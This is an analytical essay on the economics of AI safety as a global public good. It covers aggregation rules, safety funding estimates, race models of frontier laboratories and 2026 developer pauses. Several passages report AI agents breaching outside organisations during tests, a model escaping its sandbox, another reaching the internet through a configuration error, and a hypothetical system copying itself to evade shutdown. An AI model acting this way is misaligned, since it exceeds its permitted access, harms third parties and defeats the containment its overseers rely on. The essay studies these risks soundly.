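Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, notes that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the costly experimentation. A leading company that publishes a safety method may reveal how it trained its model, which could help competitors catch up.

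A safety method can fail on other laboratories' systems even when it is fully disclosed. Suppose the best laboratory finds a method that removes 90% of the risk from its own system but only 80%, 50% and 10% from three competitors' systems. Improving the method for the laboratory's own system would help the third competitor little, and money would do more good if spent on adapting the method to that competitor's system. Methods may also fail on later, more capable systems. Human feedback, for example, depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as the tasks get harder.

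Each developer decides for itself which safety methods to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The three failing companies can read the same published research as Anthropic, so a lack of discoveries is unlikely to be the main reason for their grades. But the index also judges governance and transparency, so it doesn't directly measure adoption of particular methods.

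### Can one laboratory do most of the work?

The best-shot argument is strongest for a single, well-defined problem. Research on human feedback is closer to aggregate effort, because it grew out of many partial results that each built on what came before. These include earlier work on learning from preferences, the 2017 experiments and the simpler variant from Stanford.

AI safety also consists of several problems. Suppose a developer needs to train a system to have the intended aims, test whether it does, and limit the damage if it doesn't, and that the chances of someone solving these problems in time are 90%, 90% and 20%, respectively. If all three solutions are necessary and the chances are independent, the chance of having them all is about 16%. Making the first solution certain would raise this to only 18%, while raising the chance of the third from 20% to 50% would raise it to about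 40%. Each problem might be a best-shot good by itself, but together they behave like a weakest-link good whose links are research problems rather than countries.

If any one of the solutions were enough to prevent a catastrophe, the chance of success would already be above 99%. Presumably they can only partly substitute for each other, since a good method of containing a dangerous system would reduce the harm from poor training but might not eliminate it.

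There is some evidence that companies leave certain problems alone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers on three topics and didn't expect the companies' incentives to study them to improve much:

- deliberately building small misaligned models in order to study them
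- the safety of many AI systems interacting
- designs that are safe from the outset

Companies don't publish all their work, so a lack of papers doesn't prove a lack of research.

AI systems that can do research themselves could let one laboratory do a much larger share of all safety research. Suppose ten laboratories have 50 safety researchers each, so each accounts for 10% of the work. If AI systems then add the equivalent of 1,000 researchers at the leading laboratory and 50 at each of the others, the leader's share rises to 54%. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI already spends about ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

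However, a thousand copies of one model may contribute far less than a thousand independent researchers, because the copies are likely to overlook the same things. Someone also has to check their work, particularly if the research is meant to find out whether models like them can be trusted. A second laboratory with a different model could therefore be valuable for the same reason as a second space agency with its own design for an asteroid mission.

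Testing AI systems may become a bottleneck. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that tests become less informative as models master the easier questions or are trained on the answers. Replacing these tests takes experts who can write questions near the limit of what the models can do, and such experts are scarce. Part of the evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, but the argument doesn't depend on its data.

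### Safety findings that raise capability

A method that makes AI systems safer can also make them more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox, a term they also apply to safety measures that need advanced capabilities to work. They think some safety work, such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans, is fairly easy to separate from capability. Other work is closely tied to it, such as making systems more reliable or supervising them on tasks that people can't easily judge. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could help people oversee it or build a stronger one.

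Training from human feedback made chatbots less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. It also made them useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of investment in more capable models.

Guest and colleagues point out another way a real safety improvement can backfire, which they call the dangerous valley. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion from releasing a system, and customers would gain another $40 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion and the world $10 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but the world gains only if it is below 0.5%. At a 20% risk, the developer doesn't release the system. If new research reduces the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and the world takes on an expected loss of $500 billion for a gain of $50 billion. Further research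 that reduced the risk below 0.5% would make the release worthwhile for the world as well as the developer.

Safer methods can also encourage developers to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a prize and share the risk of a disaster. In the model, when each unit of safety effort reduces risk more, the laboratories race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. Because most of the gain remains, this link between safety and speed looks like a reason to choose safety projects carefully rather than to stop funding them.

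### Spending on safety research

According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Some individual funders now give more than that. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects recent figures, but notes that many are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

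| Source | Available figures | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Macroscopic Ventures plans $100 million for 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Longview's running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. | Some of it may go to other causes |
| Governments | Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Canada committed C$50 million over five years in 2024. | These sums also pay for testing and policy advice |
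| Companies | No comprehensive total | Safety work overlaps with product work |

The philanthropic figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Adding the money that research groups receive would count much of it twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's supporters.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an online history of the field, concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Venture investors expect a return, so their money is likely to go to products that customers will buy.

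Company spending is the hardest to estimate. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at the companies, and each costs $2 million a year including computing power, the total is about $600 million a year. The headcount and the cost per person could each easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

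A reasonable guess is that AI safety research receives between $1 billion and $3 billion a year from all sources. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at about $250 billion in 2024, and that investment has grown since, so safety research probably receives around 1% as much or less. This comparison doesn't show that spending on safety research is too low, because it doesn't estimate what more research would be worth.

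### Jones's estimate of optimal spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much people alive in the United States today should be willing to pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. The estimate covers every way of reducing the risk, so research would be only part of the spending. It gives no weight to future generations.

The model has a single moment of danger after T years. If the country spends a share x of its GDP on prevention every year until then, the remaining risk is

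δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^(xT)

This is Jones's formula, slightly rearranged. The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part, and xT is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years and each life is worth $10 million.

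Jones finds that spending 15.8% of GDP every year is optimal in this case and would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks from 0 to 2%. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in another third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, at least 100 times the rough total given above for safety research.

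These results seem too high, because the model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. At the baseline, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two thirds of that risk.

The same problem affects the figure of 1% of GDP. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years comes to $3.1 trillion. On the baseline assumptions, it would remove about 7% of the removable risk, which is worth about $1.1 trillion to 340 million Americans at $10 million per life. The spending would break even only if the starting risk were about 2.7%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 2.7% isn't an extreme assumption. But his conclusion then depends on a fairly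 high risk, whereas he presents it as holding even at 1%.

The assumption that $31 trillion would remove half of the removable risk is also a guess. The first few billion dollars might do much more good per dollar than the average because funders can start with the best projects.

A more useful question is therefore how much an extra $1 billion would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth spending. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so the reduction would have to be more than about one in 3.4 million. Research doesn't have to be very effective to meet that standard, although nobody can measure such small changes in risk.

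### What developers gain from safety

Developers already have good reasons to pay for some of this research. A company that sells an unreliable system loses customers, and one whose system causes a disaster may face lawsuits and new regulation. Guest and colleagues accept that developers have strong incentives to make systems more useful, and warn that public money for such work might only replace what companies would have spent anyway. Blomquist and colleagues add that treating AI safety as a global public good could discourage private research if it requires companies to share findings they paid for.

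The incentive is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a $1 billion project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. At $10 million per life, the project is worth $34 billion to Americans, but it is worth $10 million to the company's shareholders if they consider only the value of their shares. Counting the lives of 5,000 employees would add only 5%. The company would still fund the project if it also expected an extra $1 billion in profit from a better product. Whether private research is enough therefore depends largely on how much of it customers will pay for.

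Research that won't soon lead to a product is the least likely to pass this test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because its costs come first and much of its benefit goes to others. Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about tests of AI systems. In their model, a company that captures a fifth of a test's value stops investing when another dollar would still bring society $5.

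*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also expects safety to be underfunded by default and proposes a joint international research project. One large country might still gain by paying alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. The United States fits that description, since in the example above it would get back $34 for every dollar it spent even if no other country contributed. But the United States spent very little on the early asteroid surveys, even though they were also a very good investment for it.

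## Safe development and deployment of AI

Even if one laboratory discovers a safety method that everyone can use, each developer still has to build and run its own systems safely. If any one developer's system could cause a global catastrophe, the least careful developer with a capable enough system determines the risk for the whole world. This is the weakest-link argument for AI, and Blomquist and colleagues also classify basic safeguards and monitoring as weakest-link goods.

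The argument holds only if a single failure can spread across the world and nobody else can contain it. That depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

An accident is a failure nobody intended, such as an AI system mismanaging a power grid. Most accidents would harm the system's users and the people around them. Total harm is roughly the sum of the harm from each system, so a careful developer with a billion users may cause more than a careless one with a thousand. Similarly, in July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights because so many organisations used the product. Most of the computers were working again within a week.

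Customers give developers some reason to prevent ordinary accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing firms, which bear the cost when the model misbehaves. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of its investment. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would not be customers.

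Misuse fits the weakest-link rule better. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can try every available system and needs only one that works, like the enemy in Barbieri and Malueg's model who looks for weapons wherever the guard is weakest. But the least careful developer isn't always the most dangerous, because the danger also depends on how much its model would help an attacker. Suppose a frontier model would raise an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its safeguards defeat nine attempts in ten. It then adds one point on average, so a weaker model that has no safeguards and adds two points is more dangerous. If the frontier model's safeguards defeated only seven attempts in ten, it would add three points and become the weakest link.

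Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developer didn't intend and people can't stop it. A single system that could copy itself to other computers and outwit everyone trying to shut it down would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The weakest-link argument is strongest for loss of control, though the system's capability matters as much as the developer's care. A careless developer far behind the frontier might build a system that escapes but that others soon shut down.

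Incidents in 2026 showed that one developer's lapse can harm organisations that have no say in how it runs its tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

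### How many developers count

A weakest-link good is easier to supply when fewer actors have to contribute. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that perhaps a dozen companies can do it, most of them in the United States and China. A dozen is closer to the size of the large groups that failed in the weakest-link experiments than to the pairs that succeeded, but developers can watch and talk to each other, which the students in those experiments could not.

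Safety depends on more actors once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with the hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models, six to seven months behind American ones.

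The lag before open-weight models catch up is the time defenders have to prepare. If defenders need a year to get ready for a dangerous capability and open-weight models catch up in six months, people are exposed for the remaining six months. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Hardware still limits what people can do with those weights, since a few computers can't run thousands of copies at once as a large company can.

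Stronger defences may contain a weaker actor's failure, which turns a weakest-link good into a weaker-link one. While OpenAI was testing its own security, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. Users who install one are better protected against an attacker with a less capable model.

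This works only if defenders get the better model and use it before attackers have something similar. It also works better for software than for biology, because a programmer can fix a flaw in hours, whereas people need months to test a vaccine and manufacture enough of it.

### Builders who profit from the risk

AI developers earn their revenue from the same activity that creates the risk. If development slows down, their shareholders, their employees, the companies that sell them chips and the governments that want an economic or military lead all lose something. By contrast, nobody makes money by increasing the risk of an asteroid impact, and no industry depended on smallpox when WHO set out to eradicate it.

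Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The buyers presumably expect the company to grow.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how everyone gains a little when society can cope with AI failures, while the burden falls on the few who have to slow development, restrict what they release or keep emergency capacity in reserve. Those few have a much stronger reason to lobby than the many who would benefit. Coal companies are in a similar position. The makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could sell substitutes, but a developer whose advantage lies in being first has nothing comparable to sell.

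In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. The letter says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Three recent economic models address how strong that pressure is and what could overcome it.

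### Racing or pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety:

D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities, and X is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. There is no danger while D is zero or less. When D is above zero, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

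The main result concerns two firms that start level with each other and with safety. They may race, which means developing at full speed forever, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disasters strike once D is above zero. If λ is the same at every such level, the result is:

- Racing only, if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β)
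- Racing or pacing, if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α
- Pacing only, if λ is above (1 − g)α

Suppose full speed adds one unit of capability a year, safety advances half as fast, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The firms' profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. Because pacing lowers growth by five percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5% a year. Above 15%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

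Between 5% and 15%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a brief period of safety. As in the weakest-link experiments, each firm needs to be confident about what the other will do.

Pacing also becomes impossible if the firms have already gone too far ahead of safety. With a hazard of 10% a year and a discount rate of 12%, the two firms in this example would stop and wait only if safety could catch up within about 4.3 years. Otherwise they would keep racing, because waiting would expose them to the danger for too long while their profits stood still.

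Unlike real developers, the firms in this model know exactly how much capability is safe. Mengesha points to the climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, and argues that AI developers have the same problem. Two firms that both want to pace themselves may fail to do so because they disagree about what speed is safe.

Secrecy makes pacing harder too. In another version of the model, a firm can hide its newest system from its rival until it deploys it. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a hazard of 6% a year, firms can sustain pacing only if progress can be hidden for no more than about 17 months. At 5.5%, the limit is about eight and a half months.

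This version assumes that hidden systems create neither profit nor risk until they are deployed. OpenAI's experience contradicts that. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share a risk of disaster. Each makes one permanent choice about what share of its computing power it devotes to making AI more capable, and arriving early improves its odds of winning. The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

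Slowing down is worthwhile only if it makes people sufficiently safer. The paper works out how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard over the whole period:

- Under a common rule for all laboratories: r
- For a laboratory deciding alone: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of laboratories, κ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. In the main example r is 0.25%, so under a common rule a month of delay must reduce the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. The better chance a head start gives it at the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of 8.25.

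The table gives the results. The 20 months in the second row come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Who slows down | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory, to the common rule's pace | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, under the common rule | 69 months | 6% |

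A modest slowdown by every laboratory does more good than an extreme one by a single laboratory. When one laboratory slows almost to a stop, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the world gets about a quarter of the common rule's benefit.

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The paper also assumes that laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and sets κ to the value that produces this split, so κ isn't evidence of how much real developers care about being first.

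In the model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. This result is in tension with the concern about open-weight models. But publishing everything would also help attackers and foreign rivals, which the model does not include, so a measure that slows the race could make misuse worse.

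### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion of the three. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy ends the race. Its system works safely with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the system is worth V, costs I to deploy and leaves nothing for the loser, the payoffs are:

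- Country that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Country left behind: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Suppose V is $1 trillion, I is $0.2 trillion, D is $10 trillion and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The country that deploys can expect to lose $1.4 trillion and the other $2 trillion, so each would rather go first. Doubling D raises the losses to $3.4 trillion and $4 trillion, but going first is still better by $0.6 trillion.

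Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which countries deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it covers any V between $0.25 trillion and $2.75 trillion. Doubling D raises the upper end to $5.25 trillion.

A larger catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each country puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% from its own system and 30% from its rival's. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion loss by ten percentage points, which is worth another $1 trillion. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as developers who justify competing in this way.

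The result depends on each country expecting the other to deploy at any moment. If both waited until the chance of catastrophe had fallen to 5%, the first could expect to gain $0.25 trillion and the second to lose $0.5 trillion, which is much better for both than deploying now. But each would want to deploy slightly before the other. Expecting this, each would deploy earlier still, until neither waited at all. The size of the catastrophe therefore gives both countries a strong reason to want an enforceable agreement, but without one it doesn't stop them from deploying immediately.

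### Where the models disagree

The three papers give different answers to whether greater danger would slow the race.

| Paper | What each actor chooses | Whose conduct sets the danger | Does greater danger slow the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed, at every moment | The more capable firm | Yes, if it is high enough |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | One research share for the whole period | All laboratories together | Unclear, since κ changes with the assumed danger |
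| Tan | When to deploy, once | Whoever deploys first | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether actors can respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down, watch the rival and speed up again, so each can reward the other's restraint. In Tan's model, countries cannot do this because the first deployment determines the outcome.

Today's AI market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies release new AI systems every few months, and several earn large revenues at once. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also notes that AI may be a race with no finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Tan's model would become more relevant if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

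None of the three models uses the strict weakest-link formula, because all the actors start out equally careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever firm is furthest ahead, so a reckless firm in second place adds no danger. In the three-laboratory model, the hazards add up. The weakest-link argument concerns differences in care between developers, which these models don't examine except in Tan's case of countries that distrust each other's safety.

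### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the firm ahead waits for the other to catch up. But if every developer followed such a policy in a close race, none would have a large enough lead to pause.

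OpenAI paused training in August, after the sandbox escape that Heath describes, and again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

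Tan predicts that a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, and OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against that. However, the pauses were short, and the second ended once OpenAI had repaired its defences, which a company has its own commercial and legal reasons to do. The pauses show that OpenAI would stop to fix a known fault, but not that it would give up its position in the race to make the world safer.

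Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a September essay, calling for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such evaluators make pacing easier to sustain by reducing how long a developer can hide its progress.

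On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News, he said that no safety incident prompted the decision. The company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, but its smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

This comes closer to voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses do, but six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the 51-month difference between racing and the common rule in the three-laboratory example. Askell and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more readily when they lose little if others don't reciprocate, as with a short delay. A delay long enough to change the risk much would expose a company to larger losses.

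Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough and wants a federal law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for the law, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from completely taking over their own improvement. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

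The US government has not agreed to slow development. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside audits at each company but sets no limit on speed. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. In the three-laboratory model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would race faster.

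### The case against slowing down

Slowing down may be unnecessary if the pressure to race is weaker than in these models. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about what customers and regulators want. If that is true of AI, a developer loses little by taking extra time, and ordinary commercial caution may provide much of the restraint that developers lack in these models.

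If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it also means that some people die who could have been saved. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 15 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than that only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. People who think the danger is large will expect a year of safety research to reduce it by far more than this, while those who put the whole risk at a fraction of a percent can reasonably oppose the delay.

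Slowing development might not reduce the risk. The three-laboratory model assumes that a year of safety research cuts later danger by about 64%. If the research achieved nothing, slower development would increase the danger, because people would live with risky systems for longer. The benefit of a pause depends on what researchers learn during it, and a pause that also stops them from studying advanced systems could waste much of the time it gains.

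Another objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk considers this less likely than many people think, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. It expects that limiting American developers' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models would leave the gap about the same, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

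These estimates are uncertain and apply to a moderate slowdown. If American developers followed the common rule from the three-laboratory example, Chinese developers would have 51 extra months to catch up. They would then take the lead and could continue the race among themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. The common rule in the three-laboratory model partly supports this worry, because it maximises the laboratories' combined payoff without counting their customers' interests or the public's losses in a catastrophe. A pace that suits the laboratories could be slower than their customers want or faster than is safe for everyone else.

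## Funding, liability and treaties suited to each rule

Governments can pay for protection, make somebody liable when it fails, or bind each other by treaty. Each can reduce underprovision under one aggregation rule but do little, or even make things worse, under another.

### Best shot: paying one or two providers

Suppose a best-shot project costs $12 billion and is worth $5 billion to each of four countries, so none of them would pay for it alone. If they split the bill, each pays $3 billion and gains $2 billion overall. One country might still drop out, because the other three could pay $4 billion each and would go ahead without it. The four can prevent this by agreeing that nobody pays unless everybody signs, as long as the other three really would abandon the project if one refused.

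A prize is useful when the funder doesn't know who is likely to succeed, but too large a prize attracts too many attempts. Suppose a solution is worth $2 billion, each attempt costs $100 million, and each has an independent 30% chance of success. Six attempts would be best, since a seventh would add only about $70 million in expected value. A $1 billion prize, split between all who succeed, would attract nine attempts, while a $700 million prize would attract six. The funder can also require winners to publish their methods. But a prize needs a clear test of success, which is easier to write for a vaccine than for a method of controlling AI systems that don't exist yet.

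For better-shot goods, the funder may want a main provider and a backup. Arce and Sandler give an example in which three countries can each contribute up to two units. Their combined payoff is 17 if one country contributes two units and the others nothing, 22 if two contribute two units each, and 21 if all three do. The group therefore does best when the third country free rides.

### Weakest link: raising the lowest contribution

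In the earlier example with four keen countries and one reluctant one, the reluctant country stopped at 0.7 units of effort, which held the chance of successful protection at 0.50 for everyone. If one of the others raises its effort from 0.7 to 5 units, that chance stays at 0.50. The extra spending helps only if it raises the reluctant country's effort.

Donors can do this with aid in kind, such as staff, equipment or vaccines. But the reluctant country wants only 0.7 units of protection, so it cuts its own effort by one unit for every unit of aid until it contributes nothing. The first 0.7 units of aid therefore add no protection, and reaching the joint optimum of 2.1 takes 2.1 units of aid instead of 1.4. Donors can avoid this waste by giving aid only if the recipient keeps up its own effort.

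Aid in kind in effect turns a weakest-link good into an aggregate-effort one, as Caparrós and Finus (2016) point out in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*. This brings back free riding, now among the donors. Each of the four keen countries gains about 2.4 when protection rises to the joint optimum, so any of them could supply all the aid and still benefit, but each would rather another did. The smallpox campaign had a similar problem raising money.

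Money works better than aid in kind if the recipient can do the work more cheaply than the donor. If the recipient lacks the skills, as India did with smallpox, aid in kind is more useful. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues warn in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* that people often mistake spending on global public goods for aid, which distorts decisions about how much to spend. A rich country that pays for disease surveillance abroad also protects itself.

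### Aggregate effort: matching, taxes and tariffs

Under aggregate effort, the aim is to make contributing more attractive to every country. Suppose a fund matches countries' effort one for one. If all five countries value protection at 10, they and the fund together supply 3.0 units instead of 2.3, and the risk of failure falls from 10% to 5%. A four-to-one match would reduce the risk to the joint optimum of 2%.

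However, the countries' own contributions would fall to 1.5 units under the smaller match and 0.8 under the larger one. The fund would supply the rest, and each country would prefer that others pay for the fund. Matching therefore works best with money that governments or donors have already committed.

A tax can work without such a fund. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, as in the climate example, a tax of $200 per tonne gives companies a reason to make every cut that costs less than the tax. But each government sets its own tax, and a government that counts only the damage at home will set it far too low.

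Treaty members can tax imports from outsiders, though they can't tax outsiders directly. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. If staying out saves a country $10 billion a year and it sells the members $400 billion of goods, a 3% tariff could cost it up to $12 billion, enough to make joining worthwhile. The members' own consumers would pay higher prices, so the threat is more believable when the tariff is small. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions relied on similar pressure. Tariffs are ill-suited to a weak link that lacks the means to comply, because they only make it poorer.

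### Who should be liable

Varian works out who should pay when protection fails. Under aggregate effort, it should be the actor who can reduce the risk most cheaply, and the fine should equal everybody else's loss. If the five countries each value protection at 10, one of them would face a fine of 40 on top of its own loss of 10. It would then gain 50e^(−X) from each extra unit and would supply the joint optimum of 3.9 units by itself. (Varian's printed formula adds the fine where it should subtract it, but his result is correct.)

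Under strict liability, the responsible actor must compensate victims no matter how careful it was. Victims who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. This does no harm under aggregate effort in Varian's model, because the actor with the lowest costs should be making all the effort anyway. But he notes that if the payments are too generous, people may want to be harmed.

The result also depends on his assumption that every unit costs the same. If costs rise with effort, all five countries should contribute, and each would need to face a fine of 40. The fines would total 200 when the group had lost only 50, so they couldn't all go to the victims as compensation.

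Strict liability can fail completely under the weakest-link rule. If one of five countries must fully compensate the other four, those four make no effort, so protection is zero whatever the liable country does.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care, and an actor that falls short of it must pay for the others' losses if protection fails. An actor that meets the standard owes nothing. For two actors, the court should set the standard at the jointly best effort, x\*, where

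(v₁ + v₂)P′(x\*) = c₁ + c₂

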